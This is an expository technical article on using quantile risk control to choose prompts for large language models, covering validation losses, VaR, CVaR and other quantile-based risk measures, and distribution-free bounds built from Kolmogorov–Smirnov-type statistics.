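# Quantile risk control for choosing prompts: from validation losses to guarantees on VaR and CVaR

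## Why an average validation score is not enough to choose a prompt

Quantile risk control is a statistical method for limiting how badly a predictive system performs on its harder cases. It uses the system's losses (error scores) on a sample of test inputs to compute an upper bound on every quantile of its loss distribution, such as the median or the 90th percentile. The bound holds with a probability that the user picks in advance, whatever the shape of the distribution. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for many kinds of predictors, and *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) applied it to choosing prompts for large language models.

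Here, a prompt is text that an organisation attaches to every user's query before sending it to the model. It may contain an instruction, a few worked examples, or both. Many organisations reach their model only through a provider's interface and cannot inspect or retrain it, so the prompt is one of the few things they can change. Zollo and colleagues imagine a company choosing a prompt for a chatbot it is about to launch. The company has five instructions and five sample exchanges, and pairing each instruction with each exchange gives 25 candidate prompts.

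A prompt's wording can greatly affect a model's performance. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an older open model, scored 45.48 points apart, and the worst scored 9.38%. In another, on 20 models and 39 tasks, paraphrasing the prompt changed even the ranking of the models. Little theory exists to predict which wording will do best, so people test different wordings.

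### Loss, risk and the validation average

To test prompts, the company needs a validation set of n queries, with reference answers where the task has them. It runs each prompt on each query and gives every response a score called a loss, usually between 0 and 1, where lower is better. The loss might be the toxicity that a classifier assigns to a reply, or one minus the overlap between a machine summary and a human one.

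A risk measure is one number that summarises the losses over all the queries the deployed system could receive. The mean is the most familiar risk measure. Others, such as value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR), describe the upper end of the loss distribution.

The validation set can be seen as a sample from that larger population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions this way, as random draws from an infinite, unseen pool. The company knows the average over the draws, X̄, but its average result after launch will be the mean over the pool, μ, which X̄ only estimates. Prompt selection usually relies on the same kind of estimate. For instance, *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) defines the best prompt as the one with the lowest expected loss and estimates that loss on a finite validation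 set.

Choosing a prompt by its average validation loss X̄ can go wrong because X̄ may differ from the true mean loss μ. The choice can be poor even when the two are equal, because the mean gives little information about how the losses are spread.

### Two prompts with the same mean

Suppose prompt A produces a loss of 0.04 on half of all queries and 0.08 on the other half, while prompt B produces 0.025 on 96% of queries and 0.90 on the remaining 4%. Both have a mean loss of 0.06 (for B, 0.96 × 0.025 + 0.04 × 0.90 = 0.06). B has the lower loss on 96% of queries. But if the loss measures toxicity, all of A's replies are acceptable, while B's replies to the other 4% are highly toxic. A chatbot that handles 10,000 queries a day would send about 400 of these replies with prompt B.

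A small validation set makes the comparison less reliable. With 50 queries, there is a 13% chance that B gives no bad replies and a 27% chance that it gives exactly one. In either case, its average is 0.0425 or less, and B looks clearly better than A.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in building an overall reliability score for AI agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They left safety out of the score because averaging would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

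An experiment outside language models shows that a guarantee on the mean loss can still allow high losses in the tail. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, tuned a scheduler for a wireless network, where the loss is the delay of a data packet. They first selected a configuration with a statistical guarantee that its mean delay was at most 10 milliseconds. The mean delay stayed below 10 milliseconds, but the 90th-percentile delay did not. When they instead required the 90th-percentile delay to be at most 10 milliseconds, the configuration they selected met that requirement, and its mean delay happened to be lower as well.

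One reasonable defence of the mean is that severity can be built into the loss itself. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) does this in an example about classifying brain scans, where missing a stroke has a loss of 100 and the mildest mistake has a loss of 0.1. This works when someone can assign a number to each kind of failure and is content to trade failures off at those rates. The statistical drawback is that the simplest bounds on a mean widen in proportion to the largest possible loss.

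The other reply is empirical. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), a study of 132,000 prompt variants, found that high-performing prompts tend to have low output variance, which suggests that choosing a prompt with a good average often brings stability too. That is probably right, though some of the association may be automatic, because a loss between 0 and 1 with mean μ cannot have a variance above μ(1 − μ), so a very low mean forces a low variance. But a tendency across thousands of prompts does not guarantee that the particular prompt a company is about to deploy will be stable.

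### Describing the whole distribution of losses

Describing the losses in more detail than their mean requires a way to write down the whole distribution. For example, one prompt might have these losses on ten validation queries, in order of arrival: 0.12, 0.03, 0.40, 0.06, 0.09, 0.02, 0.85, 0.08, 0.05, 0.20. Sorting them from smallest to largest gives the order statistics, written X(1) to X(10).

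| | X(1) | X(2) | X(3) | X(4) | X(5) | X(6) | X(7) | X(8) | X(9) | X(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Share at or below | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The average is 0.19, and seven of the ten losses lie below it.

The loss CDF (cumulative distribution function), F(x), is the share of queries in the population whose loss is at most x. The bottom row of the table gives its sample estimate. For example, six of the ten losses are at most 0.10, so the estimate of F(0.10) is 0.6. On a graph, the estimate is a step function that rises by one tenth at each order statistic.

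The quantile function, Q(β), works in reverse, giving the smallest loss x for which F(x) is at least β. In the sample, the quantile at β = 0.5 is 0.08, because five of the ten losses are at or below 0.08 and fewer than five are at or below any smaller value. At β = 0.9 it is 0.40. At β = 0.95 it is 0.85, the largest loss, because the other nine make up only 90% of the sample.

The quantile function reveals prompt B's failures, which the mean hid, but only at a high enough level β. At β = 0.97, the quantile is 0.08 for A and 0.90 for B. At β = 0.95, it is 0.08 for A and 0.025 for B, so B looks better because all its failures are in the top 4% of its losses. A user who cares about rare failures has to decide how rare before choosing β.

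Sample quantiles mislead in the same way as sample averages. The chance that ten random queries include none from the worst tenth of the population is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Then even the largest observed loss doesn't show how large the losses in the worst tenth are. The company needs a bound on the population's quantiles that accounts for the chance of drawing such a sample.

### What α and δ promise

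A guarantee of this kind has two settings. The risk threshold α is the largest value of the risk measure that the user will accept. The failure probability δ is the permitted probability that a stated bound is wrong. If R stands for the true risk of the prompt that the procedure approves, the promise reads

P(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability here is over the random draw of the validation set, since each prompt's true risk is fixed. If δ = 0.05 and 100 companies each drew their own validation set and followed the same procedure, on average no more than five would approve a prompt whose risk exceeds α. So δ limits how often the procedure approves such a prompt, not the share of bad responses. α and the risk measure determine how bad the responses may be.

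Farzaneh and Simeone caution that the approved choice need not be the best one, that failures can still happen after deployment, and that performance may vary from one condition to another. The guarantee only limits how often the procedure selects a setting whose risk is above α. In their test on an image classifier, with α = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, picking the setting with the lowest validation average led to a risk above α in 53% of 100 random splits of the data, compared with 3% for a procedure with a guarantee. Searching many candidates for the lowest average favours those that scored well by chance, so guarantees for a whole list of prompts need a correction.

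### "Distribution-free", and what it still assumes

Methods in this family are distribution-free, meaning that the guarantee makes no assumption about the shape of the loss distribution. The guarantee also holds for a poor model, as Angelopoulos and Bates stress in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), though the bound will be high.

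The textbook 95% interval for a mean, X̄ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on an approximation that becomes accurate as n grows. For prompt B, 13% of 50-query samples contain no bad reply. Every loss in those samples equals 0.025, so the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0.025, although the true mean is 0.06. The interval therefore misses the true mean at least 13% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. Distribution-free bounds hold at every sample size, but they are wider.

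The bound is guaranteed only if the validation queries are independent draws from the same distribution as the queries the system will receive in deployment. If they come from a different distribution, the bound applies to that distribution instead, and queries that are not independent hold less information than n independent ones would.

Miller measured the second problem on real test sets. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get all of them wrong. Accounting for these groups roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of n, the test was only about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which repeats the same school mathematics problems in many languages, but rose by only a tenth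 on RACE-H, so the size of the increase depends on how alike the grouped questions are.

Similarly, running a prompt five times on each of 100 queries does not produce 500 independent losses. A model's replies also usually contain some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so Zollo and colleagues require the same temperature in validation as in deployment.

### Hoeffding's bound on the mean

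The simplest bound of this kind concerns the mean and dates from 1963. For n independent losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality states that

P(μ − X̄ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

The left side is the probability that the validation average falls short of the true mean by ε or more. Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for ε gives a margin to add to the average. With probability at least 1 − δ,

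μ ≤ X̄ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

At δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.173 for 50 queries, 0.055 for 500 and 0.027 for 2,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many queries.

The formula depends on the losses only through their average. If prompts A and B both average 0.06 on 500 queries, both get a bound of 0.115, and any α that admits one admits the other. Bates and colleagues present this formula only as an illustration and recommend tighter bounds, including some that account for how much the losses vary. One of these, the empirical Bernstein bound, would give roughly 0.080 for A and 0.098 for B, whose losses vary more. But both figures still bound only the mean, and a mean of 0.098 is compatible with a loss of 0.90 on more than a tenth of all queries.

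### From prediction sets to prompts

Quantile risk control goes back to tolerance regions, which statisticians developed in the 1940s. A tolerance region is a range, built from data, that contains, say, 90% of future observations with 99% probability over the draw of the data. The settings α and δ are modeled on these two percentages.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, applies a related idea to machine learning. It produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Glenn Shafer and Vovk's *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains the method, which scores how much a new example differs from earlier ones. In the common version, the user computes the score on held-out examples, sorts the results and takes one of these order statistics as a cut-off. With 99 held-out examples and a 10% error rate,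 the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, and the prediction set keeps every answer that scores no higher.

The conformal guarantee averages over both the held-out data and the new case, as Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) note in *Conformal Risk Control*. A user with an unlucky held-out sample may therefore get sets that fail more often than promised. Bates and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with risk-controlling prediction sets, which keep the expected loss below α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of that sample. Their proof needed the candidates to be ordered so that larger prediction sets never have higher loss, and prompts have no such order.

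*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) removed the restriction. For each candidate setting, the method tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds α, and it approves the candidate if the test rejects that hypothesis. This works for any finite list of candidates, including a list of prompts. In the paper's worked examples, the risk was again an expected loss.

In December 2022, Snell and colleagues used the order statistics, which are the sorted losses, to construct a curve that lies on or below the loss CDF with probability at least 1 − δ. Inverting that curve gives an upper bound on the quantile function, which in turn gives bounds on the mean, any single quantile and averages over the tail. Zollo and colleagues applied this approach to choosing prompts in a paper that first appeared in November 2023, to their knowledge the first use of distribution-free methods for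 that purpose. Their procedure needs only the model's outputs, so it works through a provider's interface, as long as the provider does not change the model without the user's knowledge.

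## Risk measures built from quantiles: VaR, CVaR and their relatives

A whole quantile function is more detail than most decisions need. A company that wants to compare prompts, or to hold them to a limit α, has to reduce the curve to one number. Snell and colleagues do this with a weighted average. A weight function ψ(p) assigns a weight to each quantile level p between 0 and 1, and the quantile-based risk measure is

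R = ∫₀¹ ψ(p) Q(p) dp,

where ψ is never negative and integrates to 1.

The weights integrate to 1, so risks are on the same scale as losses. For example, a prompt with a loss of 0.3 on every query has a risk of 0.3 whatever the weights. No weight is negative, so raising the quantile function Q anywhere cannot lower the risk. An upper bound on Q therefore gives an upper bound on every measure in the family.

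The table gives the weights for four common measures. The last column shows each measure's value when the ten losses from the earlier example (the three largest were 0.20, 0.40 and 0.85) are the whole population, with β = 0.8 and an interval from 0.7 to 0.9.

| Risk measure | Weight ψ(p) | Question about the users | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 at every level | What is the average loss over all users? | 0.19 |
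| VaR at β | All the weight at p = β | What loss does a share β of users not exceed? | 0.20 |
| CVaR at β | 1/(1 − β) for p ≥ β, otherwise 0 | What is the average loss of the worst-served 1 − β share of users? | 0.625 |
| VaR-interval from β₁ to β₂ | 1/(β₂ − β₁) between the two levels, otherwise 0 | What is the average loss of users ranked between β₁ and β₂? | 0.30 |

Each of the ten losses takes up a tenth of the range of p, so equal weights give the ordinary average. CVaR at 0.8 puts a weight of 5 on the top fifth of the range, so it averages the two largest losses, 0.40 and 0.85. Snell and colleagues recommend the VaR-interval when nobody knows exactly what share of users to set aside as outliers. In all four questions, "users" is shorthand for the queries in the validation set, so a person who sends many queries counts many times.

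Spectral risk measures use weights that never decrease as p rises, so a worse loss never counts for less. The mean and CVaR qualify, but VaR and the VaR-interval do not, because their weights drop to zero above a certain level. Every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels. *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* (2026), for instance, tests a blend of 95% mean and 5% CVaR at 0.9, which gives a weight of 0.95 below the 90th percentile and 1.45 above it.

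### What VaR leaves out

VaR is the easiest tail measure to explain. Limiting VaR at level β to α is the same as requiring a loss of at most α in at least a share β of cases (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008, *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*). Zollo and colleagues' imaginary chatbot company, for example, requires at least 92.5% of replies to have a toxicity score of no more than 0.05, which limits VaR at β = 0.925 to α = 0.05.

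The rule places no limit on the other 7.5% of replies. Suppose prompts C and D both produce a loss of 0.10 on 90% of queries. On the remaining 10%, C produces 0.15 and D produces 0.95. VaR at 0.9 is 0.10 for both prompts, while CVaR at 0.9 is 0.15 for C and 0.95 for D. VaR can also jump when β changes slightly. For example, D's VaR rises from 0.10 at β = 0.9 to 0.95 at β = 0.91. CVaR changes continuously with β, so it depends less on the exact level the user picks.

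Prompts A and B, which had the same mean, also show the difference. B has the lower VaR at 0.9 (0.025 against 0.08), just as it had the lower quantile at 0.95. But B has the higher CVaR at 0.9 (0.375 against 0.08), because the worst tenth of its losses includes all its failures: (0.04 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.025) / 0.10 = 0.375.

CVaR is never below VaR at the same level. The quantile function never decreases, so all its values above level β are at least Q(β), and so is their average. A prompt that meets a limit on CVaR therefore meets the same limit on VaR, but the reverse doesn't always hold, as prompt D shows. CVaR can be a very loose upper bound on VaR. For prompt B at level 0.9, CVaR is 15 times as high as VaR.

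### Pass/fail losses and ties

Some losses take only two values, such as 0 when a model-written program passes its tests and 1 when it fails. If a prompt fails on a share q of queries, its VaR at β is 0 when q is at most 1 − β, and 1 otherwise. At β = 0.9, prompts that fail on 1% and 9% of queries both have a VaR of 0, and prompts that fail on 11% and 60% both have a VaR of 1.

For a pass/fail loss with failure rate q, CVaR is q/(1 − β) until it reaches 1. At β = 0.9, this is ten times the mean, so a 1% failure rate gives a CVaR of 0.1 and a 9% rate gives 0.9. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) show in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* that, more generally, the mean determines CVaR whenever imperfect results are rarer than the tail share 1 − β, because the tail then contains all of them. For rare pass/fail errors, CVaR therefore adds no information beyond the mean. Zollo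 and colleagues bound the mean in their code-generation experiment, where the loss is pass/fail.

Losses with few possible values also produce ties, in which many queries share the exact loss at quantile β. In an example adapted from Bourigault and colleagues, the loss is 0 on 88% of queries, 0.5 on 8% and 1 on 4%. VaR at 0.9 is 0.5. People often describe CVaR as the average of the losses beyond VaR, but here that description has two readings, and both give the wrong answer:

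- Losses strictly above 0.5 make up 4% of queries and average 1.
- Losses of 0.5 or more make up 12% of queries and average about 0.67.

The worst 10% of queries consist of the 4% with a loss of 1 and three quarters of those with a loss of 0.5. CVaR is therefore (0.04 × 1 + 0.06 × 0.5) / 0.10 = 0.70. The integral accounts for this split because Q(p) is 0.5 for p between 0.9 and 0.96 and 1 above that. Sarykalin and colleagues give a similar example with six equally likely losses and β = 7/12, where the worst 5/12 of outcomes are the two largest losses and half of the third largest.

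### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

CVaR also has a definition that does not mention quantiles. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved that for a random loss X,

CVaR at β = min over t of { t + E[(X − t)₊] / (1 − β) }.

Here t is a trial cut-off, (X − t)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds t (or zero if it does not), and E is the average over the population. Raising t by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and lowers the second by about P(X > t)/(1 − β) times that amount. The total falls as long as more than a fraction 1 − β of losses exceed t, so it reaches its minimum when t equals VaR.

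In the example with ties, the expression in braces equals 0.8 at t = 0, 0.7 at t = 0.5 and 1 at t = 1. The minimum, 0.7, matches the CVaR above and occurs at the VaR of 0.5. The 1999 proof assumed a continuous distribution without ties. The pair's follow-up paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), also covered discrete distributions.

With sample data, the sample average replaces E. For the ten losses and β = 0.8, setting t = 0.20 gives 0.20 + (0.20 + 0.65) / (10 × 0.2) = 0.625, as in the table.

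Rockafellar and Uryasev wanted to find investment portfolios with low CVaR. Their expression is convex in t, and often in the portfolio as well, so a computer can minimise over both at once without getting stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one. A company with 25 prompts doesn't need this, since it can sort each prompt's losses and average the largest. But the formula also gives an upper bound on CVaR for any value of t. Because it divides the average excess by 1 − β, any error in that average is multiplied by 10 at β = 0.9 and by 20 at β = 0.95.

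### Choosing between VaR and CVaR

VaR does not change when the losses above it get larger. Sarykalin and colleagues regard this as a strength when the tail data are poor and a weakness when they are good. Tail data for language models can be poor because an automatic classifier often supplies the loss. Suppose a toxicity classifier wrongly gives 2% of replies, all harmless, scores near 1. VaR at 0.9 then moves to what was the 92nd percentile, which may be a small change, but CVaR at 0.9 can rise by as much as 0.2.

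The main argument for CVaR is that severity usually matters. Another is that the CVaR of a sum of losses is never more than the sum of their CVaRs, whereas VaR can violate this rule. Suppose each reply in a two-reply conversation has a 4% chance of being harmful, independently of the other, and the loss is the number of harmful replies. VaR at 0.95 is 0 for each reply, but it is 1 for the conversation, because the chance of at least one harmful reply is 7.84%. CVaR at 0.95 is 0.8 for each reply and about 1.03 for the conversation.

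CVaR's drawback is that it depends on the part of the distribution with the least data. With 500 validation queries and β = 0.95, it averages only 25 losses. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning, where standard methods for improving CVaR learn only from the worst few runs in each batch and discard the rest.

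Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, note that a behaviour with probability p appears on average Np times in N random tests, so direct testing reveals little about the rarest behaviours. Their method instead generates increasingly severe cases in stages and multiplies the stages' probabilities. It can estimate small probabilities from as few as 200 evaluations, but it draws its prompts from an artificial distribution, so the results do not show how often a behaviour would occur in deployment.

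CVaR is less stable than VaR by an amount that depends on the losses. Sarykalin and colleagues describe simulations with samples of 1,000 in which VaR and CVaR at 0.95 had similar errors for a portfolio with nearly normal losses, but CVaR had much larger errors than VaR for one with a heavy tail. They also call it unfair to compare the two at the same β, because CVaR describes a more extreme part of the distribution. In one credit-risk example, CVaR at 0.95 equalled VaR at 0.99. Losses between 0 and 1 cannot have the enormous outliers that cause the worst trouble in finance.

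VaR is the better choice for a company that considers every reply with a loss above some threshold equally unacceptable, or that distrusts its highest loss scores. CVaR is better if some failures are much worse than others, provided the validation set is large enough to have a reasonable number of losses in the tail.

### CVaR in language-model evaluation

In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) use CVaR at 0.95 as their main measure of social harm. They ran 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and had three other model instances judge each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. They combined the judgements into one score on a logarithmic scale, where higher is worse. Each model's CVaR is its average score on roughly its worst 45 prompts. They propose excluding any model whose CVaR exceeds a chosen tolerance, which is the same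 kind of rule as a limit α.

Two of the older models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had nearly equal means of 0.463 and 0.449. Claude's mean was slightly better, but its CVaR was worse, at 3.78 against Gemini's 3.50. Abhishek and colleagues conclude that averages hide the worst behaviour. Their results support this only weakly, since ranking the 11 models by mean or by CVaR gives the same order except for this pair. CVaR does add a measure of how bad the worst responses are. The study's uncertainty intervals come from resampling the data, so they are approximate and carry no distribution-free guarantee.

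Estimating CVaR is expensive for workflows in which a language model reviews answers over several calls, because the entire workflow must be run many times and most runs contain no serious failure. Where an evaluator can query the steps separately, Bourigault and colleagues use a small pilot to find the steps whose uncertainty most affects CVaR, then spend more of the budget on those steps. On financial questions with six calls per run, the mean squared error was 2.4 to 3.4 times lower than with complete runs at the same cost. The method does not give an upper bound on CVaR.

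### Measures outside the family

Some useful quantities are not weighted averages of the quantile function with non-negative weights. One is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. Applied to losses, it is 0 when every query has the same loss and approaches 1 when a few queries account for nearly all of it. In terms of the quantile function,

Gini = ∫₀¹ (2p − 1) Q(p) dp / ∫₀¹ Q(p) dp.

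The weight 2p − 1 is negative below the median, and the formula divides by the mean. For the ten losses, the Gini coefficient is about 0.58. It measures only how evenly the loss is spread across queries, so a prompt with a loss of 0.9 on every query scores a perfect 0 even though its losses are high. A company would need to combine it with a measure of the losses' size.

Limiting the Gini coefficient requires lower bounds on the quantiles as well as upper bounds, because the distribution is more unequal if the small losses are smaller than they appear.

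The same is true of differences between groups, such as Zollo and colleagues' example of the gap in median loss between male and female users. If the median is at most 0.30 for one group and at least 0.10 for the other, the first group's median exceeds the second's by no more than 0.20. Without the lower bound of 0.10, the gap could be as large as 0.30. To limit the gap in both directions, the company needs an upper and a lower bound for each group. Zollo and colleagues obtain the lower bounds with a technique that Zhun Deng and colleagues introduced in 2023.

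## Bounding every quantile at once, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound

To bound a quantile-based risk measure, the company needs an upper bound on the quantile function Q, but it has only n validation losses. Quantile risk control first constructs a step function G, the CDF lower bound, that lies on or below the loss CDF F everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ, then inverts G to get the upper bound on Q.

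Inverting a lower bound on F gives an upper bound on Q because a lower curve reaches any given height at a larger loss. Suppose G(0.40) = 0.53. If F lies on or above G, at least 53% of queries have a loss of 0.40 or less, so Q(0.53) is at most 0.40. In general, if x is the smallest loss at which G reaches p, then F(x) ≥ G(x) ≥ p, so Q(p) ≤ x.

A company that cares about one quantile can use a simpler method. The order statistic X(k) is below Q(β) only if at most n − k losses are at least Q(β). Each loss is that high with probability at least 1 − β, so the binomial distribution bounds the probability of this event. With 500 queries and δ = 0.05, the 462nd smallest loss is a valid upper bound on Q(0.9).

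That bound covers one level, whereas CVaR and the VaR-interval average over a continuous range of levels. The usual way to cover several levels is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ among them. Snell and colleagues use it in their comparisons, with grids of 10 levels for the VaR-interval and 50 for CVaR. A bound on the whole CDF makes dividing δ unnecessary.

*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses the same property in statistical model checking, which estimates how a system behaves by simulating it many times at random. Tools for this had previously given guarantees only for means. With one bound on the CDF, the paper gives intervals for quantiles, CVaR and other measures simultaneously, all at the original δ.

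### The population rank of each loss

F(X(i)) is the share of the population whose loss is at most the i-th smallest validation loss. We can think of it as that loss's rank in the population. The company cannot calculate the rank without knowing F, but it knows how the ranks vary from one validation set to another.

Suppose first that F is continuous, so ties never occur. The rank of one random loss X is at most p exactly when X is among the lowest share p of losses, which has probability p:

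P(F(X) ≤ p) = P(X ≤ Q(p)) = p.

The rank is therefore uniform, meaning it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, a person picked at random is as likely to be in the shortest tenth of the population as in the tallest tenth, however heights are distributed.

With n independent queries, the ranks are n independent uniform random numbers. Sorting the losses also sorts the ranks, so F(X(1)), …, F(X(n)) have the same joint distribution as n uniform numbers in increasing order, written U(1) to U(n). This is true for any continuous F, which is why the method can be distribution-free.

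Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman (2013), in *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation*, give the mean and variance of each sorted uniform:

E[U(i)] = i/(n + 1),  Var[U(i)] = i(n − i + 1) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

In the earlier example with ten losses, the largest was 0.85. Its expected rank is 10/11, or about 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The fifth smallest loss has an expected rank of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.14.

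### From a test statistic to a step function

Low ranks are the dangerous ones. If the largest of ten losses has a rank of 0.7, then 30% of queries produce higher losses than any in the validation set, and the sample makes the prompt look better than it is. The company needs heights b_1, …, b_n such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every U(i) is at least b_i. Many lists of heights satisfy this condition, and raising one height usually means lowering another. Snell and colleagues settle the trade-off by choosing a statistic of the form

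S = min over i of s_i(U(i)),

where each s_i is a function that never decreases. It converts the i-th rank into a score, with a low score for a suspiciously low rank, and S is the worst of the n scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, for example, corresponds to s_i(u) = u − i/n, the rank minus the share of the sample at or below that loss.

The critical value s_δ is the highest cut-off for which P(S ≥ s_δ) is still at least 1 − δ. (Snell and colleagues' formula has the lowest such cut-off, evidently a slip, since every sufficiently low number qualifies.)

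The height b_i is the smallest rank u for which s_i(u) ≥ s_δ. If S is at least s_δ, all n scores are at least s_δ, so every U(i) is at least b_i. The heights depend only on n, δ and the statistic, so the company can calculate them before it runs any queries. It should also choose the statistic beforehand, because the failure probability can exceed δ if it tries several and keeps whichever gives the lowest bound computed from the observed losses.

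The procedure inverts a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether a sample could plausibly have come from a particular distribution. The test computes the ranks the losses would have under that distribution and rejects the distribution if S is below s_δ. The company has no particular distribution to check, so it keeps every CDF that the test would not reject and looks for a curve that lies below all of them.

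The heights give n points (X(i), b_i) that F must pass through or above. F never decreases, so between two points it cannot fall below the height of the left one. This gives the following step function, where x_max is the largest possible loss.

| Range of x | G(x) |
|---|---|
| Below X(1) | 0 |
| From X(i) up to X(i+1) | b_i |
| From X(n) up to x_max | b_n |
| x_max and above | 1 |

Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, call this the conservative completion of the points. It has the highest mean of all the CDFs consistent with the points. Raising it anywhere would be unsafe, because a population could have this CDF. In such a population, no loss lies strictly between two observed ones, and a fraction 1 − b_n of queries have the largest possible loss.

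G reaches 1 only at x_max because the sample gives no evidence of how large unseen losses are. If the loss has no maximum, G never reaches 1, and quantiles above b_n have no finite upper bound. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the bound for those quantiles is 1.

### Why the bound holds with probability 1 − δ

The proof is a chain of four inequalities:

P(F ≥ G everywhere) ≥ P(F(X(i)) ≥ b_i for all i) ≥ P(U(i) ≥ b_i for all i) ≥ P(S ≥ s_δ) ≥ 1 − δ.

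It is easiest to follow from right to left:

- P(S ≥ s_δ) ≥ 1 − δ by the definition of the critical value.
- Whenever S ≥ s_δ, every U(i) is at least b_i, by the definition of the heights.
- The ranks F(X(i)) behave like the sorted uniforms U(i), so for a continuous F the two middle probabilities are equal.
- If every rank is at least b_i, then F ≥ G everywhere. For x between X(i) and X(i+1), F(x) ≥ F(X(i)) ≥ b_i = G(x). Below X(1), G is 0, and from x_max upwards F is 1.

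Whenever F ≥ G everywhere, the bounds on all quantiles and all quantile-based risk measures hold simultaneously. The company can therefore pick its risk measure after seeing the losses. It can also report a new one if the reporting requirements change, as in Snell and colleagues' example of an external auditor changing them.

The argument also covers tied losses, such as pass/fail scores. We can produce each loss by drawing a uniform number U and taking the quantile Q(U). This gives the right distribution because P(Q(U) ≤ c) = P(U ≤ F(c)) = F(c). Q never decreases, so the i-th smallest loss comes from the i-th smallest uniform number, and X(i) = Q(U(i)). By definition, Q(u) is the smallest loss at which F is at least u, so F(Q(u)) ≥ u. Hence F(X(i)) ≥ U(i).

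Ties can only raise the ranks. Suppose a prompt fails on 10% of queries. A uniform draw of 0.35 gives a pass, and its loss of 0 has rank F(0) = 0.9 rather than 0.35. The second inequality in the chain may then be strict, which makes the bound hold more often than δ requires. If several validation losses are equal, G rises at their shared value to the largest of their heights.

Ties can still make a bound looser. Budde and colleagues give an example in which half the outcomes equal 1 and half equal 2. The median is 1, because exactly half of the outcomes are at most 1. Any statistical lower bound on the CDF must stay below 0.5 at 1, so the upper bound on the median is 2 however large the sample. This problem occurs when the chosen level falls exactly at a jump in the quantile function. With enough data, a slightly lower level avoids it.

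### Computing the critical value

Inverting each s_i at a trial cut-off r gives a list of trial heights. Raising r raises the heights, which lowers the probability that all n sorted uniforms stay at or above them. The company wants the highest r for which this probability is at least 1 − δ. Bisection finds this r by testing the midpoint of an interval known to contain it, keeping the half that r must be in, and repeating. Thirty halvings shrink an interval of length 1 to about one billionth.

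Each test needs the probability itself. Simulating many sets of n uniform numbers is easy but imprecise. The exact value is

n! ∫ from b_n to 1 ∫ from b_(n−1) to u_n … ∫ from b_1 to u_2 du_1 … du_(n−1) du_n.

The factor n! appears because n different numbers can be arranged in n! orders, all of which give the same sorted list. Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz worked out an integral of this kind for six observations in 1939, but the algebra quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of observations grows. A recursive formula from 1968 becomes inaccurate above about 120 observations, because it multiplies very large numbers by very small ones and the rounding errors grow too large.

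Moscovich (2020), in *Fast calculation of p-values for one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov type statistics*, gives an algorithm that handles hundreds of thousands of observations. The algorithm takes upper limits B_i on the sorted uniforms instead of lower limits b_i. Replacing each uniform u by 1 − u converts the lower limits into upper ones, with B_i = 1 − b_(n+1−i).

U(i) is within its limit B_i exactly when at least i of the uniform numbers are at or below B_i. A direct algorithm goes through the limits in increasing order, storing the probability of every possible count. At each limit, it updates these probabilities and discards the counts below i. There are n limits, up to n counts at each, and up to n earlier counts that could lead to each one, so the work grows with n³.

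Moscovich replaces the uniform numbers with a Poisson process, in which events occur at random at a constant average rate. When the process produces exactly n events, their positions behave like n uniform numbers. The chance of a given number of new events does not depend on the count so far, so the fast Fourier transform can update all the counts together. Moscovich also jumps over roughly √n limits at a time and then subtracts the cases that broke a limit on the way. Each of these cases has exactly one first violation, so none is subtracted twice.

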